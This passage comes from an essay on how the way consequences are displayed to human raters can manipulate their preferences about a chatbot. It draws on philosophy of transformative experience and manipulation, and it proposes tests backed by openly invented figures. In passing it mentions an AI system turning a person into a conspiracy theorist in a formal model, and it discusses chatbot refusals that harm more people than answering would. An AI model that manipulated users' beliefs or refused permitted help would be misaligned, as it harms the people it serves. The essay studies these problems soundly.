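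Paul argues that some real decisions have the same structure. A person born deaf can't know what hearing is like before getting a cochlear implant, and the implant may change much of their life. People who have never had a child can't know what attachment to their own child will feel like. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, also teaches people something no description could, but leaves them otherwise much the same. Decisions are harder when people can't imagine the experience beforehand and it also changes what they care about.

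A simulation can only partly fill this gap. It could show prospective parents the sleepless nights and the first steps, but it couldn't give them the attachment, which Paul considers one of the most important parts of becoming a parent. She accepts that people can learn from testimony and could decide entirely on evidence about how others respond, but she argues that this would remove their own perspective from a decision about their own life. She recommends that they instead decide whether they want to discover who they will become.

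Her argument is weaker when people choose rules for others. Someone deciding whether a chatbot should answer a million strangers' medical questions has no reason to prefer their own imagined experience to good statistics about what happened to those strangers. The argument still shows why informed preferences can't settle every case, because people don't know enough to judge a transformative experience before they have it, and afterwards they judge it by standards the experience gave them.

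### Judging the process instead of the result

If neither set of preferences provides a neutral standard, a developer can examine how the change came about. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem* (2023), which argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann tentatively judges a change by how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A folk fan who suspects they are missing something in techno and spends a few weeks listening to it easily meets this standard. The fan meets it less well if a streaming service gradually replaces their folk music with techno, although they could still cancel the service.

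Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls as their benchmark because people who want opposite results can accept the same procedure. Talking to people who disagree is not a partisan method, even if it shifts one party's supporters more than the other's. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that participants keep their autonomy because they change their minds mainly by recognizing reasons they endorse.

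But a fair process can reach a bad result. If every expert in a discussion shares the same false belief, the participants may adopt it even after a balanced debate. The standard also means little until somebody specifies what fairness requires. The raters in the painkiller case chose to take part and could stop watching at any time, so they had some control. But they had no reason to suspect that the people harmed by refusals had been left out, so they couldn't ask to see them.

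If fairness requires showing the harms of each option, both of the developer's displays fail, including the one that led to the informed answer. This seems right for a developer who will reuse the method, because the next one-sided display may favor the wrong option.

### Approval from the person whose mind changed

Another possibility is to let the person decide whether a change was acceptable. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these desires meta-preferences and distinguishes them from preference-change preferences, which concern how a preference forms. A rater could be glad to have become more cautious about medical questions and still resent the film that caused the change.

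The best argument for this criterion is that it leaves the decision to the person being influenced. It also exposes the usual assumption in full-information theories that the ideal self is calm, free of pressure and has plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that preferring these conditions is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Two raters could therefore watch the same upsetting simulation and reasonably disagree about whether it clarified or distorted their judgment. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

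However, a change can itself cause the person to approve of it. The vampires are delighted to be vampires, and Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist in one of the formal models, would be grateful to the system. The criterion can also fail in the opposite way. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't.

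Bykvist's case is a problem for Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement constraint. The constraint limits how dissatisfied people can be with a course of events, judged by their preferences at the end. Dissatisfaction is high if they would rather have had an alternative that was readily available. The person in Bykvist's example would be dissatisfied either way, so a strict enough limit would rule out both marrying and staying single. Kanwal and Tran mention that a developer could measure endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. That would help with regret that passes quickly, but not with regret that lasts as long as the marriage.

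The rater who now favors refusing would probably endorse the change if asked, since everything they saw was true. Their endorsement would be better evidence of reflection if they gave it after learning that nobody had simulated the consequences of refusing.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have also tried to define unacceptable influence directly. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) groups most theories of manipulation into three families.

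Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. This definition explains why hypnosis and subliminal advertising would be manipulative if they worked as well as people imagine, but it leaves out guilt trips, which people do think about. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that people couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition fits the painkiller case well, because raters can see the simulation but not the selection behind it. It doesn't fit nagging, which is manipulative even though people notice it.

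Defining manipulation more broadly, as any influence that isn't rational, would include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which aren't obviously manipulative even when viewers learn nothing new from them. If that is right, a developer doesn't manipulate raters just by making a simulation vivid.

Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. In 1996, Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if the person focuses too much on something less relevant to the choice. This account most clearly explains what is wrong with the painkiller simulation, which contains no falsehood but directs attention to 10 harms and away from 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy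 also warns that merely giving people information might manipulate them through the selection of what to include. For example, nutrition labels may lead people to choose food for their health instead of its taste.

Supporters of this account disagree about whose standards matter. Noggle and Claudia Mills hold that people manipulate others only if they themselves regard the belief or reason they offer as faulty. On this view, a developer who sincerely thought that refusals were harmless would be innocent of manipulation. Others ask whether the belief or reason is actually faulty, so a sincere developer could still be manipulating people.

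In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk objects that the trickery view "fails where it matters most." He instead treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method reveals reasons to the other person. This would cover a developer who never checked what happened after refusals. It could also cover one who let a training process choose the simulations because they raised ratings, even if nobody meant to mislead.

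The remaining family of theories defines manipulation as pressure short of coercion, such as emotional blackmail. The painkiller simulation puts no pressure on raters. But if they believed the company would stop sending them work for favoring certain answers, they would be under pressure even if the display were perfectly balanced.

Every display has to start with something, but that doesn't justify every selection a developer might defend as unavoidable. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice, make the same argument. For example, a surgeon has to mention either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it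 closes. A good result doesn't settle the matter either, since few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person.

None of these definitions covers every clear case, and some philosophers doubt that any could. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can skip the definition, identify the feature of the influence that seems manipulative, and ask whether that feature is a problem.

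### Six tests for a display of consequences

Developers can follow Barnhill's advice by testing a display for specific faults. The following six tests draw on the criteria and experimental evidence above, but no philosopher or study cited proposes them as a set.

| Test | What the developer does | Criterion that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Checks every fact and predicted outcome, including how often it occurs | Full information |
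| Equal display | Shows the rates and a typical case for both options | Fair process, and the trickery account's standard for attention |
| Order and format | Randomly varies which option comes first and whether raters see text, numbers or video | Fair process and full information |
| Disclosure | Tells raters how the display was made, shows them what it left out and asks again | Endorsement, and the hidden-influence account |
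| Persistence | Asks again after several weeks | Endorsement over time |
| Independence | Has someone with no stake in the answer choose and simulate the cases | Fair process and the negligence account |

Accuracy is necessary but far from sufficient, as the painkiller simulation and the two accurate graphs of investment returns show.

Showing the consequences of both options equally is difficult. If the options had harm rates of 1% and 3%, a rater who watched one randomly chosen case for each would have about a 96% chance (0.99 × 0.97) of seeing no harm. If each rater watched one person harmed by an answer and one harmed by a refusal, the two harms would seem equally common, so raters need to see both rates as well as the cases. Even then, the harm from a refusal is harder to film than a chatbot's bad answer, because the answer is visible on the screen and the harm from a refusal happens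 later, when the person guesses alone.

The test of order and format should compare groups, because individuals often change their answers even when the order and format stay the same. Suppose 70% of raters want the chatbot to refuse when they first see the harm from answering, and 40% do when they first see the harm from refusing. Averaging these to 55% would hide that the majority view depends on the order. The experiments on preference reversals suggest that some judgments will fail this test however carefully people answer, and the argument about the order of lives suggests that more information won't always help. When a judgment fails, the developer should record that the answer depends on the order and not treat either version as the true preference.

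Choice blindness weakens the disclosure test, because a rater who stands by a judgment after learning about the selection may just be defending an answer they believe is theirs. Some of the display's influence may also survive disclosure, as it did in the experiment on chatbot transparency, and some raters may become too suspicious. Showing raters the missing cases should help, because it gives them something specific to reconsider.

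Persistence is the weakest of the tests, because people can forget good reasons and, as with the dementia film, stable answers may come from lasting persuasion. But asking again lets the developer check whether the stored answers still describe the people who gave them.

Independence removes a motive for steering but doesn't prevent mistakes, such as making the simulated customers too keen in the matchmaking study, so an independent simulator still has to pass the accuracy test.

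### Running the tests together

A developer could run several of these tests in one experiment by randomly assigning raters to different displays. Afterwards, every group would see all the cases and both rates, learn how its own display was made, and answer again. These invented results show the share of raters who want the chatbot to refuse the painkiller question:

| First display | First answer | After seeing everything |
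|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 39% |
| Harm from answering only | 75% | 55% |
| Harm from refusing only | 25% | 36% |
| Both harms and rates, answering first | 40% | 40% |
| Both harms and rates, refusing first | 37% | 38% |

The last two rows are close together, so order matters little when the display is complete. Compared with no display, the two one-sided displays moved raters 25 points in opposite directions, so the choice of which consequences to show had a large effect. Four of the groups ended up between 36% and 40%. The raters who first saw only the harm from answering stayed at 55%, even after they had the same information as everyone else. Disclosure didn't fully undo the effect of what they saw first, so the developer would do better to use answers from people who saw a complete display from the start.

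About 40% of those people still want the chatbot to refuse, even though they were shown that refusals harm three times as many people. They may have misunderstood the figures, which the developer could check by asking them to state the rates. They may also believe that a company is more responsible for harm caused by its chatbot's answer than for harm that follows a refusal. That is a disagreement about values, which a more complete display wouldn't necessarily change.
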